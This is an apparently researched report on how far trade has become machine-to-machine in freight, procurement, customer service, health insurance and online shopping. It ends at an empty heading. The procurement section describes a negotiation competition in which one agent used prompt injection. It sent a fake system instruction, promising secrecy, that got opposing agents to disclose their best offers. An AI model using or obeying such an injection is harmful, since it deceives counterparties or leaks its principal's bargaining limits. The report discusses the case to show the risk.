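In a May 2024 demonstration, an AI voice agent called Felice talked a carrier down from $800 to $700. Pulley (2024), in *FleetWorks.ai Showcases Automated Freight Negotiation Call*, reports that the broker's staff then only had to make a final confirmation call. Because staff still had to confirm the deal, even the broker's side doesn't count as a machine decision. FreightCaviar's *These Three Companies Are Creating Freight Broker AI Agents* describes a similar demonstration by another company, HappyRobot.

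Carriers can buy voice agents that call brokers, such as the Numeo product that Paiziev (2026) describes in *What Is Automated Broker Calling?*. Numeo's *The Carrier's Guide to AI Agents in Freight* says that a human dispatcher makes 30 to 50 outgoing calls a day and that an agent can make far more. It also says that strong accents and loading dock noise still cause trouble. These pages are advertising, and they show that the products exist but not how many loads they book.

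There seems to be no documented case of a carrier's AI phoning a broker's AI, negotiating with it and booking a load. Such calls have probably happened, since both kinds of product are on sale, but the public evidence consists of demonstrations in which an AI talks to a person.

There is also little reason to connect two programs by telephone. Each would have to convert its offer into speech and the other's speech into text, when an API could send the same price in a fraction of a second. The telephone is useful for reaching carriers that have no software. Voice agents therefore let brokers automate their own side while drivers keep answering the phone, which raises the share of bookings automated on one side much faster than the share automated on both.

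### How many loads have software on both sides

In Trimble's survey, 29% of carriers and logistics providers used AI in accepting loads and dispatching trucks. This figure can't be multiplied by C.H. Robinson's 100% to get the share of deals automated on both sides, because the two describe different deals. The 100% refers to quotes that a broker gives shippers, while the 29% refers to companies deciding which loads to haul.

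The 29% figure is also shaky. Trimble's *Transportation Pulse Report 2026* is based on an August and September 2025 survey of just over 230 people in Europe and the United States. Half of them worked for shippers, so the 29% represents roughly 33 people, and sampling error alone could move it by about eight points either way. It counts respondents rather than loads, and "logistics providers" can include brokers.

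A dispatcher who picks a load from an AI ranking is using AI but still making the decision. Only 13% of the carriers and logistics providers supported fully autonomous decisions in a transportation management system. That figure is a better guide than AI use to how many would let software commit a truck to a load, though some of the 13% may not have done so yet.

The estimates below assume that these percentages are shares of loads and that brokers and carriers meet at random. The broker percentages are also assumptions, because nobody seems to publish the real figures.

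| Loads on which software decides for the broker | Two-sided share if software decides for 13% of carriers | Two-sided share if software decides for 29% of carriers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3% |
| 50% | 7% | 15% |
| 100% | 13% | 29% |

A reasonable estimate for brokered spot loads in late 2026 is 1% to 7%. The low end is more likely because the survey reached executives, who are unlikely to include owners of a single truck.

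Carriers' plans don't suggest that most freight will soon be booked machine to machine either. In a survey, 36% of carriers said autonomous or semi-autonomous agents were suited to bargaining over spot quotes, and 34% said they were suited to accepting loads and dispatching. If all these carriers fully automated those tasks and every broker did the same, software would make both the carrier's and the broker's decisions on only about a third of loads.

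### Containers and air cargo

Shipping lines and airlines have gone further than truckers in selling space electronically. For containers, the evidence comes mostly from INTTRA, a booking platform that a group of shipping lines created in 2000. In 2018 it handled 26% of all ocean freight bookings and 52% of electronic ones, according to *Changing the default* (Johnson, 2024), so about half of all bookings were electronic. By 2024 the electronic share was at least 60%.

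Maersk, one of the largest shipping lines, took 85% of its short-term bookings through its own online platforms in 2022, as Wackett (2022) reports in *Confident Maersk Builds $19 Billion M&A War Chest*. But contracts covered about 70% of its volume. If the rest was all short-term business, these online bookings made up about a quarter of what Maersk carried.

Often, an electronic booking is just an employee filling in a web form instead of sending an email. To book by software with several shipping lines, a customer has to build and maintain a separate connection to each, or go through a platform such as INTTRA. The Digital Container Shipping Association (DCSA) wrote a common booking standard to solve this. *Reaching 'critical mass'* (Johnson, 2024) reports that by July 2024 none of DCSA's nine member lines, which carry about 70% of ocean freight, had adopted it. The South Korean line HMM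 has since tested the standard. Before the test, it received bookings through EDI, web portals, emails and phone calls, according to DCSA.

Airlines sell most of their cargo space to freight forwarders, companies that arrange transport for shippers. *Air Cargo Distribution*, a report by the airlines' trade association IATA, says that customers could book about two thirds of air cargo capacity online, up from 3% in 2019. WebCargo's *Webinar* (2026) puts the share at around 80%, though WebCargo runs a booking platform and benefits from a high number. Both figures measure the capacity available to book online, not actual bookings. At Air France KLM Martinair Cargo, 85% of bookings were made online in November 2024, according to Cargo Newswire's *Air France KLM Martinair Cargo Sets New Record for Online Booking Penetration* (2025), and the share later reached 91%, according to Air Cargo News.

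Electronic bookings have also become more reliable. *Air Cargo Digitization Data* (Brill, 2026) reports that airlines accepted 71.4% of digital bookings on WebCargo in 2021 and 86.5% in 2026, while cancellations by airlines fell from 8% to 2.8%. This matters for automation because a forwarder that has to phone the airline to confirm its space can't leave the booking to software. Airlines' systems now answer a WebCargo request in 6.2 seconds on average. In IATA's 2023 survey of 24 companies, replies to quote or booking requests took up to six hours on average, which suggests that people handled many of the requests.

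The forwarder's side still needs automating. In the process IATA describes, the forwarder sends the shipment's details, the airline offers several options, and the forwarder chooses one. If airlines' software sold 80% of shipments, forwarders' software would have to choose the option for more than 62.5% of those for machine-to-machine deals to exceed half of the market (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). No one has published how often forwarders' software makes this choice. In Asia, many bookings use space that airlines have allotted to forwarders in advance, so people have already agreed on part of the deal.

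Forwarders have started to automate quoting, the step before choosing a carrier. In October 2026, C.H. Robinson introduced agents for global freight that cut quoting times from days to minutes, according to The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (2026). An agent that can compare carriers' prices for a quote could also book the space. Air cargo on spot rates looks likely to reach the threshold before spot trucking does, because its sellers are already mostly automated and its buyers are companies with software departments.

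### Small carriers, fraud and lost cargo

Most US trucking companies have only a few trucks, while brokerage is becoming more concentrated. C.H. Robinson agreed in October 2026 to buy its rival RXO for $5.8 billion (Fisher, 2026, *C.H. Robinson’s $5.8B RXO acquisition aims to lead freight consolidation*). The merger would let one company's software arrange more loads, but it would not automate the carriers.

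Small carriers could automate too. An owner who drives all day and has no dispatcher might gain more from an AI agent than a large fleet would. But the agent would need data on where the truck is, how many more hours the driver may legally drive and whether the driver wants to be home on Friday. In Trimble's survey, 57% of carriers and logistics providers named poor data and gaps between systems as the main barrier to AI.

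Fraud is a more serious obstacle. A thief can pose as a real carrier, accept a load, and then either steal it or pass it on to another carrier and keep the payment. Software can check a registration number and an insurance certificate in seconds, but an impostor may have copied both. When an unfamiliar AI voice calls about a load, the broker also has to find out whether the carrier authorised the call. Brokers are therefore likely to keep a person involved when they deal with a carrier for the first time.

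Breakdowns, storms and late warehouses create much of the work that Bozeman assigns to people. They matter less for the two-sided share because they usually happen after the booking. A dispatcher who finds a replacement truck doesn't change who made the original deal, although hiring that truck may be a new deal.

Liability depends on the value of the cargo. A load that costs $1,750 to move might contain $20,000 of juice or $500,000 of electronics. US law generally makes the carrier liable for cargo it loses, but the carrier's insurance may not cover the full value, and the shipper may also pursue the broker. A broker can limit this risk by letting its software book only low-value cargo with carriers it already knows. Machine-to-machine deals would therefore probably account for half of all truckloads before they accounted for half the value of the goods shipped.

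## Business procurement

A business purchase can involve four decisions: what to buy, from whom, on what terms, and when to reorder. A biscuit factory that needs cardboard boxes has to specify a box that fits its packing machines, choose a box maker, and agree on a price, a payment deadline and how much notice either side must give to end the contract. After that, it only has to order more boxes when stocks run low. At many companies, software has handled reordering for decades, and more recently it has started to negotiate terms. People still make most of the decisions about what to buy and from whom.

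### Reordering by EDI

Reordering was easy to automate because a simple rule can decide when to do it:

reorder point = daily use × delivery time in days + safety stock

If the factory uses 2,000 boxes a day, delivery takes five days and the factory wants 3,000 boxes in reserve, it should reorder when stock falls to 13,000. With EDI, the order then goes through in four steps.

1. The factory's stock program creates a purchase order and sends it to the box maker's computer. In X12, the main US standard, a purchase order is message type 850. It has fixed fields for the item number, quantity, price and delivery date, so nobody has to read it.
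2. The box maker's computer checks the order against the agreed price and the available stock.
3. It replies with an acknowledgement, message type 855, which accepts the order, rejects it or proposes a change, such as a later delivery date.
4. When the boxes leave, it sends a shipping notice and an invoice. The factory's software pays if the order, the delivery and the invoice match.

No step in ordering through electronic data interchange (EDI) needs a person, but a company can have a planner check each order before it goes out. EDI only transmits the order, so an EDI order doesn't prove that software decided to buy.

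EDI carried 71.7% of US merchant wholesalers' electronic sales in 2010, according to the Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2010*. That was about $1.02 trillion, or 18% of everything these wholesalers sold. EDI's share of electronic sales had fallen from 88% in 2000, according to Net Solutions' *How much of B2B commerce is digital?*. In the UK, EDI sales grew by about a quarter between 2009 and 2019, while website sales, where the buyer is more likely to be a person, more than tripled. In 2019, both were about £334 billion.

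Newer US figures combine all electronic orders, including those sent by email. In 2023, such orders made up 35.9% of wholesalers' sales and 67.6% of manufacturers' shipments, according to Net Solutions. Machine-to-machine purchases have to be electronic, so these percentages are upper limits, and machines can't have dominated US wholesale trade by value in 2023. The electronic share of wholesale sales was 24.6% in 2010 and, according to the Census Bureau (2021), 33.3% in 2019. If it keeps rising at its average pace since 2010, it will pass one half around 2039, and the machine-to-machine share will be lower.

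Manufacturing could be much closer to machine dominance. Machines would dominate it if software decided for both buyer and seller in 74% of electronic shipments by value. In transportation equipment, where 80.7% of shipments were electronic, 62% would be enough. Orders for car parts may well have reached that level, but transportation equipment also includes finished cars and aircraft. Manufacturers' figures also include shipments between plants of the same company, which are not really sales.

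### Whether a reorder counts

A box reorder can count as a new deal even if people negotiated the contract, because the box maker's computer can refuse the order or offer a later date, and the factory may not have promised to buy any boxes that week. Metered API calls don't count as new deals because they carry out a decision already made, and the seller normally has to serve every call its customer makes.

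A reorder counts as a machine-to-machine transaction if the buyer's software decides whether, when and how much to order, and the supplier's software can accept or refuse. It doesn't count if the contract fixes a delivery of 10,000 boxes every Monday, or if the supplier has promised to fill every order at the agreed price.

Amazon's purchases from brands show how open such contracts can be. According to *Amazon Annual Vendor Negotiation*, a guide from Reason Automation, a consultancy that advises brands, people negotiate the terms each year, but ordering and pricing are "completely automated". The guide also warns that Amazon sometimes stops ordering to put pressure on a brand, which would be harder if the annual terms committed it to buy. Amazon's automated orders are therefore new decisions and, on the broad reading, they are machine-to-machine when the brand's software confirms them.

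### Walmart's negotiating chatbot

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without any negotiation. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022) explains that hiring more buyers to negotiate with these small suppliers would have cost more than it gained. Walmart instead licensed a chatbot from Pactum. Fortune (2021) wrote that Pactum's co-founder, Martin Rand, wanted to take the human out of "at least one side" of a negotiation.

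In January 2021, Walmart Canada began a three-month pilot of a chatbot that negotiated with suppliers. The chatbot mainly asked for more time to pay or a discount for paying early. In return, it could offer 30, 60 or 90 days' written notice before Walmart ended a contract, which Walmart had been able to do immediately. Suppliers answered in their own time and could make counteroffers. The chatbot followed structured scripts, so it was closer to a rule-based algorithm than to an AI agent.

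Walmart invited about 100 suppliers to negotiate with a chatbot, and 89 took part. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the participants, in an average of 11 days. Walmart had hoped for agreement with 20%. It saved an average of 1.5% on the spending under negotiation and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. After Walmart added suppliers in the United States, Chile and South Africa, the chatbot closed deals with 68% of the suppliers it approached and saved 3% on average.

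Walmart chose these suppliers from companies it had already approved, which sold it things for its own use, such as shopping carts and fleet services. It also looked for accurate payment data, obvious room for better terms and suppliers that would welcome a chance to negotiate. A random sample would probably have agreed less often. Of the suppliers interviewed, all of which had reached a deal, 83% called the system easy to use. Michael DeWitt, who co-wrote the article, also led the project at Walmart.

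A person decided for the supplier in every negotiation in the pilot, so these deals were automated on one side only.

### Newer deployments

More than 50 large companies now run $55 billion of spending through Pactum's software, according to Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous*. Pactum describes this money as "under management", which may include purchases that the software only checks, so the number of completed negotiations is more informative. Pactum has published such figures for the industrial company Honeywell (*How Honeywell is Running Autonomous Procurement at Enterprise Scale*) and for an unnamed customer (*Estimate your ROI with AI negotiation*). Vertice (2026), which launched a software-buying agent in September, has published similar totals. All of these figures come from the sellers themselves.

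| Buyer | Negotiations | Spending | Average per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeywell | over 2,500 | over $500 million | about $200,000 |
| Unnamed Pactum customer | over 11,000 | over $131 million | about $12,000 |
| Vertice's customers | over 4,000 | $500 million | about $125,000 |

By the end of 2023, Honeywell had connected more than 4,600 suppliers, which accounted for $13 billion of its spending, to a network for electronic orders, confirmations and invoices, according to SAP (2024), which runs the network. That is about 26 times the negotiated spending Pactum reports for Honeywell. More than 1,000 Honeywell buyers and planners also use the network, so many of the orders may still begin with a person.

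A company can also call a negotiation autonomous even when a person approves the result. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart's software agrees replenishment terms for cheap, frequently bought items without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, an expert approves the final agreement, so only Walmart's side of these deals counts as a machine decision.

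Suppliers seem to be much further behind. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of US businesses used AI, and wholesalers used it less than average, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026). Net Solutions reports a share of 37% among businesses with at least 250 employees. These figures cover any use of AI, so the share of businesses with an agent that negotiates sales must be much smaller. The futurologist Magnus Lindkvist expects companies' agents to haggle with each other, but he says in Business Leader's *Agentic commerce* that he currently sees only "a mild interest" among the companies he works with.

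The speed of some deals doesn't show that suppliers are using AI either. Pactum's fastest deal took 87 seconds, according to Procurement Magazine (2025), but a person who likes the first offer can accept it that quickly.

### Experiments with agents on both sides

The largest experiment on bargaining between AI agents is a competition held in February 2025. In it, 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). Each agent negotiated against every other agent in three settings. In one, a buyer and a seller bargained over the price of a chair, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The other two were a rental contract and a job offer, where the agents could trade one term for another and both do better. An early version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations, but the final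 count was more than 180,000 (MIT Sloan, *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator*, 2026).

The researchers scored agents on how much they gained for themselves, how much the two sides gained together, how satisfied the other agent was, and how few turns they took. They also had another model rate each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached deals more often than colder agents but gained less from each deal. Dominant agents gained more from the deals they reached. An agent called "The Art of the Deal", with instructions to use "ruthless tactics", did badly because other agents kept walking away.

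The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by working through its goals, the importance of each term and its walk-away point. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it gained.

The agent that gained the most for itself, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, an attack that would rarely work on a person but works on language models because they are built to follow instructions. It sent what looked like a system instruction telling the other agent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, with an assurance that the answers "will not be visible to me".

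In procurement, such a leak could be expensive. Suppose the biscuit factory's agent may pay up to 60 cents a box and the box maker's agent would accept 50. If the box maker's agent learns the 60-cent limit, it can hold out for 59 cents instead of settling at 55, which would cost the factory $20,000 a year on 500,000 boxes. Inject+Voss's creator worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations, so the industry knows about the problem. A program that follows a fixed script and never treats a supplier's message as an instruction would be much harder to trick this way.

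The competition is better evidence that agents can bargain than that companies should let them. No money changed hands, each encounter was independent of the others, and GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than the models available in late 2026. Newer models may resist the trick, but the other side's agent will also have improved.

The price also depends on how capable each side's agent is. In experiments on retail prices described by Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have with equally capable ones. Walmart's chatbot saved 1.5% to 3% when negotiating with human suppliers, so a supplier with a better agent could eliminate much of that saving. In another case, an agent with a $500 budget for an iPhone agreed to pay $900. A company can guard against this by using payment software to set a spending limit that the agent can't override.

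### Why small repeat purchases come first

The buyer's time spent negotiating costs about the same whether a purchase is large or small. If a negotiation takes ten hours at $60 an hour and saves 3%, it costs $600 and pays only for purchases above $20,000 ($600 ÷ 0.03). On a $12,000 purchase, the average for Pactum's unnamed customer, it would save $360. On a $140.5 million deal, the largest that Pactum's agents have negotiated according to Procurement Magazine, it would save $4.2 million, enough to pay for a team of negotiators. Software is therefore most useful where a company has thousands of small suppliers and nobody has time to bargain with them.

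The supplier has to gain from automation too. A company that negotiates with Walmart once a year has little reason to buy an agent to do it. A distributor of light bulbs, filters and safety gloves has more reason, because it has thousands of small customers, much as Walmart has many small suppliers. Automation on both sides should therefore come first where buyers and suppliers each deal with many small partners.

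Such purchases may not need any bargaining. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) expects that for recurring maintenance and safety supplies, agents may "simply validate contract terms and place the order". The distributor's existing system can then accept the order by rule. On the broad reading, procurement is therefore more likely to become machine-to-machine through ordering than through negotiation. Distributors would still need to keep accurate prices and stock levels in a form that a buyer's software can read.

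Standard terms also make small purchases easier to automate. A program can trade ten extra payment days for a longer notice period because the company has decided in advance what each is worth. A contract to develop a new aircraft part depends on terms that are harder to value in advance, such as who owns the design and what happens if the supplier goes bankrupt. Pactum targets "playbook" negotiations, which a company would run the same way every time. Its $140.5 million deal suggests that whether a deal is routine matters more for automation than its size, though someone may well have approved this one before it closed.

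Many companies let a manager spend up to a certain amount alone and require a second signature for larger purchases. Amazon Business, Amazon's store for companies, already manages such approval chains and budget caps, according to Procurement Magazine's *Amazon Shares Agentic AI Procurement Guidance For Businesses*. A company that lets a plant manager spend up to $5,000 alone could give an agent the same limit without changing its rules. A person would still have to approve purchases above the limit.

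Small repeat purchases are also easier to audit. An auditor can check 10,000 box orders against the contract price by computer, and a mistaken order usually means some extra boxes in the warehouse. For a ten-year supply contract, the auditor also wants to know why the company chose that supplier and whether anyone involved had a conflict of interest. The law often requires public bodies to document those reasons. An agent can write an explanation, but the company still needs someone to answer for the choice if the supplier fails.

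## Customer service

After a purchase, a customer may still want something from the seller, such as a refund, a changed booking or payment of an insurance claim. In customer service, a transaction is a settled request of this kind, so a conversation alone or a question about opening hours does not count.

When an airline's software offers a passenger's agent $60 in cash or a $75 voucher, the settlement is machine-to-machine only if the agent can choose without asking the passenger. Carrying out an instruction like "cancel my gym membership" counts only if the agent still has something to decide, such as whether to accept a cancellation fee.

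### How much companies have automated

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, has one of the best-documented records of automating customer service. By the end of February 2024, its new chatbot was handling two thirds of customer service chats, according to Fortune (2024). Conversations took two minutes on average instead of 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. The chatbot's work included refunds, returns, cancellations and disputes, according to FF News, so at least some of those chats settled a request.

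In May 2025 Klarna went back to hiring people for customer service. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much focus on cutting costs could lead to "lower quality" and that customers would always be able to reach a person, according to CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. From January 2027, a California law will give customers stuck with a chatbot a way to reach a person, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

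Klarna kept the chatbot, though. Customer Experience Dive reports that it was still handling two thirds of inquiries in May 2025, and that by autumn it was doing the work of 853 full-time employees, up from 700 at the start of the year. If its share of inquiries stayed the same, it was doing more work because Klarna had more customers. Klarna said the chatbot had saved $60 million, yet the company's quarterly spending on customer service and operations rose 19% in a year, from $42 million to $50 million. The two figures are compatible because the number of active users rose 32%, so the cost per user fell by about 10%.

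Other companies report similar levels of automation. Zocdoc, which books medical appointments, says its automated assistant can schedule visits without human help 70% of the time, according to KFF Health News' *Call Centers Replaced Many Doctors’ Receptionists*. Basenor's *Grok Voice Is Now Running Starlink's Customer Support* gives the same figure for the AI that answers the phone for Starlink, the satellite internet service. When that AI gets stuck, it can schedule a call from an employee. SpaceX owns both Starlink and xAI, which makes the AI, so it benefits from a high figure.

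None of these figures measures the share of requests that software settled. Suppose 70 out of 100 callers never speak to an employee. If 20 of the 70 only wanted information and another 10 hung up in frustration, software settled 40 requests. Many callers may hang up. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a survey of 1,001 US adults for Parloa, which sells AI for customer service. More than half said they would give an automated system only three minutes before leaving. Klarna's drop in repeat inquiries is better evidence that its chatbot solves problems, but repeat inquiries also fall when customers give up.

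The figures also leave out requests that never reach customer service. Many shops let customers cancel an order by pressing a button, and a rule-based algorithm processes the cancellation. On the broad reading, the companies' side of customer service may therefore be more than 70% automated.

Smaller organisations can now buy similar systems. Amazon's cloud business announced in November 2026 that its health-care product could handle patients' phone calls by itself. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) reported that, according to the business's customers, up to 60% of such calls are about routine matters like appointments and refills. Two weeks later, *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported on new agents for customer service departments in general.

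### Agents that act for the customer

Customers have only recently been able to use their own agents. xAI's Grok Bot phones businesses, works through their menus, waits on hold, negotiates bills and books appointments, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). Only paying subscribers can use it, and they are legally responsible for its calls. It asks for approval before sensitive actions such as sending payments, according to iPhone in Canada's *xAI Debuts ‘Grok Bot’ AI Teammates You Can Give Real Work To* (2026). A cancellation that involves a fee might therefore have to wait for the customer's approval.

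Klarna now also has an AI assistant on the customer's side, which helps with shopping, bookings and returns. It opened to a small group of users on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026).

No one seems to have published counts of how many people use such agents for customer service, or independently tested how often the agents succeed. The evidence is mostly anecdotal. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* describes Megan Roszak, who used to give up on returning some online purchases. Her agent now makes the returns and has recovered $250. It also booked an appointment with her electric company, which she said saved her several phone calls and about 40 minutes.

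### Multiplying the two sides

If software settles 70% of requests for companies and agents act for 2% of customers, then under random matching, 1.4% of requests would have software on both sides (0.70 × 0.02). The 2% is assumed and probably high, since agents made only about one in 1,400 web page requests in late 2025. The table shows how the 1.4% would change if either side automated further.

| Company side | Customer side 2% | Customer side 10% | Customer side 50% |
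|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4% | 7% | 35% |
| 90% | 1.8% | 9% | 45% |
| 100% | 2% | 10% | 50% |

The main limit on machine-to-machine customer service is how few customers use agents. If companies automated everything, the share of transactions with machines on both sides would rise only from 1.4% to 2%. If companies stayed at 70% automation, agents would have to act for about 71% of customers before machine-to-machine transactions made up half of the market.

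The true share could be lower than 1.4%, because people have the most reason to send an AI agent when they expect a long wait, and long waits are most common at companies that still rely on human staff.

### Medical providers and insurers

US medical providers and health insurers are a useful test case because both are businesses and have exchanged standard electronic messages for years. When a patient needs a knee scan, the doctor's office first checks what the patient's insurance covers. It may then need prior authorization, the insurer's approval before the scan. After the scan, it submits a claim, and if the payment is late, it asks about the claim's status. The coverage check and the status inquiry only produce information. The insurer settles a request when it authorizes the scan or decides the claim.

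The industry group CAQH has long tracked how much of this work is fully electronic. The 2015 figures below come from CAQH, the 2018 figures from Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare would save $12B by adopting electronic transactions, CAQH says*, and the 2024 figures from AJMC's *CAQH Index Finds $20 Billion in Cost Savings Opportunities* (2026).

| Electronic share | 2015 | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
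| Coverage check | 76% | 85% | |
| Claim submission | 94% | 96% | |
| Claim status inquiry | 63% | 71% | 81% |
| Claim payment | 62% | 63% | 78% |
| Prior authorization | 18% | 12% | 40% |

The reported fall in electronic prior authorization between 2015 and 2018 is probably due to a change in the sample or method, since few offices are likely to have gone back to fax machines.

As in wholesale trade, the electronic share is an upper limit on the share of machine-to-machine deals. That limit is high for medical claims. A medical office's billing program can send a claim and the insurer's program can pay it by rule, so machines may already settle most medical claims on the broad reading. The figures don't establish this, because an employee may have chosen the billing codes or reviewed the claim.

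The narrow reading is much harder to meet, because an AI agent that phones an insurer usually reaches a person. Infinitus and SuperDial sell voice agents that call insurers for medical offices. Infinitus says most of the larger insurers have dedicated lines or call centres for its agents, some with specially trained staff. The insurer's employee may also have AI help. At SCAN Health Plan, software transcribes members' calls and suggests answers to the employee, who still gives the answer, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Health plan customer service reps have AI in their ear*.

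Some insurers refuse calls from AI. Fidelis Care (2026), a New York insurer, told medical providers in April and again in July that it could not accept them. It said its staff may speak only to a live person to comply with medical privacy law. Other insurers have set up lines for AI agents, so they evidently interpret the law differently.

Cigna Healthcare's *Update to our interactive voice response (IVR) phone system* (2026) reports a rise in "unapproved bot calls" and says the phone system will now disconnect callers who give none of the required information. But a caller can meet this requirement with a tax number, a member number or just a reason for the call, so the rule stops badly prepared bots but would hardly hinder a good one.

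AI calls are still a small part of the total. Infinitus cites more than seven million automated calls since its founding in 2019, an average of roughly a million a year. The insurers in CAQH's survey took more than 106 million calls in 2015. Infinitus is only one seller, and its recent yearly totals are probably well above that average, but its volume would have to grow many times over to make up most calls.

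AI agents might deal with each other sooner in prior authorisation, where insurers and providers both use AI on the paperwork. DataSpring's *2025 Index AI Module* found that 44% of medical insurers used AI in this process in 2025, and AJMC (2026) reported that more than half of medical and dental providers did. Multiplying 44% by 50% gives a 22% chance that an insurer and a provider both use AI somewhere in the process. But DataSpring asked whether anyone at the organisation had used AI, so using it to summarise a patient's file would count. The share of authorisations that AI agents settle between themselves must be far lower, and some states limit how far insurers can let software decide refusals.

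Most prior authorizations still involve manual work, phone calls or faxes, according to PHTI's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026). The electronic share rose from 35% in 2023 to 40% in 2024, according to Chief Healthcare Executive (2026). At that pace it would reach 50% in 2026, so machine-to-machine transactions could not have dominated prior authorization before then. Federal rules require insurers to offer an API for prior authorization from January 2027. CAQH found that 63% of medical insurers were still building theirs and that only 20% of providers had started to implement one.

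### Who gains from persistence

A company saves on staff when it automates customer service, but it may save more when customers give up. Suppose an online shop owes 1,000 customers $50 each, but claiming the money takes an hour on the phone, so only 400 do it. The shop pays them $20,000 and spends another $2,400 on staff to handle the calls, at $6 each. If software handles the calls for 50 cents each, the shop saves $2,200. If the customers then get software agents and all 1,000 claim, the shop pays out another $30,000.

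This shop has good reason to automate its own side but little reason to welcome customers' agents. A person whose time is worth $30 an hour may not spend two hours pursuing a $50 refund, but an agent can wait on hold all afternoon. Long calls use up part of a Grok Bot subscriber's weekly allowance, but waiting takes almost none of the customer's time. Companies used to keep sums like Roszak's $250.

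Companies have a different incentive when a request brings in revenue. Zocdoc earns money when patients book appointments, and in October 2026 it invited patients' AI agents to make bookings. Its chief executive called this a "contrarian move" because much of the industry is wary of them (Hughes, 2026, *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*). Zocdoc's own software can already complete many bookings, so a booking made by a patient's agent can be a machine-to-machine transaction. Companies will therefore probably accept agents for bookings and upgrades well before they accept them for refunds and cancellations.

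Competition may weaken the incentive to wear customers down. A shop that pays refunds promptly can win customers from one that doesn't, and four out of five people in Parloa's survey said service affected their loyalty to a brand. But this effect is strongest for things people buy often. An insurer whose members can switch only once a year, or an airline with the only direct flight, is less likely to lose customers over poor service.

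Medical billing has a similar conflict over larger sums. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs* that insurers, in their own studies, say providers' AI billing tools raise health costs, while the companies that make the tools blame the billing system. Each group has money at stake. Higher payments could mean that the tools exaggerate the care patients received, or that providers now collect money they used to miss. Vollers (2025) reports in *AI vs. AI* that patients have also begun to use AI to fight refused claims and high bills.

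### Whether cheap requests lead to machine channels

If agents make requests almost effortless, companies should receive more of them, and answering them by phone should become too expensive. Companies would then have a reason to offer agents an API or another structured channel. Some evidence from the health insurance industry supports each part of this prediction.

Stedi (2025) describes voice agents that make more than 1,000 calls a day and insurers that limit the number of questions per call or hang up on AI voices. SuperDial's *Why Are Insurance Payors Starting to Reject AI Agent Calls?* also describes a flood of calls. Both companies gain from this account, because Stedi sells electronic coverage checks as an alternative to calling and SuperDial presents its own agents as the well-behaved ones. Cigna's notice is stronger evidence because Cigna sells neither. Some AI calls replace calls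 that office staff or contractors used to make, but no public count separates these from additional calls.

Sellers of voice agents have started to use structured channels before phoning insurers. Stedi advises them to request an electronic coverage check, which takes one to three seconds, and to phone only if the reply lacks something they need. Infinitus and SuperDial say they already work this way. But these channels are older than the AI callers. Providers made 85% of coverage checks electronically in 2018, and the new prior authorization APIs exist because of federal rules. The large number of calls seems to be moving callers to channels that insurers already had more than it is leading insurers to build new ones.

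Consumer companies have fewer such channels, and complaints written with AI may not work on them. *Using AI to write complaints to travel companies won't work* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) argues that travellers' complaints to airlines, hotels and cruise lines go wrong when AI helps write them. Couch-Friedman is an ombudsman columnist who mostly hears from people whose complaints have failed, so successful AI complaints would rarely reach the column. If companies do learn to ignore AI-written complaints, they can absorb a large increase in them without offering agents a channel.

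## Consumer shopping

Most online shops have already automated their side of the sale, so the share of online shopping that is machine-to-machine is almost equal to the share of purchases that software makes for shoppers. That share was almost certainly below 1% in the 2026 holiday season, even though AI "influenced" about a fifth of online sales.

### What "AI-influenced" sales count

Suppose three people each buy a blender. The first asks a chatbot which one is quietest, then orders it from a shop's website. The second asks an agent to find one, checks the basket and approves the payment. The third tells an agent to buy a particular blender if its price falls below $60, and the agent buys it overnight. AI influenced all three purchases and an agent placed two of the orders, but only the third purchase is machine-to-machine.

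The best-known figure for AI's role in online shopping comes from Salesforce, which sells software to retailers. It reported that AI influenced 20% of global online holiday sales in 2025. For Cyber Week 2026, the week that includes Black Friday, it forecast $75.8 billion in AI-influenced sales, or 21% of the total, according to TMTPost's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026). Salesforce includes orders that followed an AI recommendation, so its figures can include a person who buys socks because a shop's software suggested them.

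The growth rates in the forecast imply that AI also influenced about 20% of sales in Cyber Week 2025. The share was therefore expected to rise by only one percentage point in a year when orders placed by agents grew many times over, so it cannot be a measure of agent buying.

The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reported that one in five shoppers started their shopping with AI, and that sales grew 69% faster at brands with their own AI shopping agents. Those agents work for the seller, and the brands that installed them may have been growing faster anyway.

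Adobe counts only the people who reach a US shop's site by clicking a link in an AI service. On Cyber Monday 2026, this traffic was 91% higher than a year earlier, and these visits were 72% more likely than others to end in a purchase, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). These visitors also spent 94% more time browsing than others, which suggests that many were still making up their minds.

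### Orders that agents place

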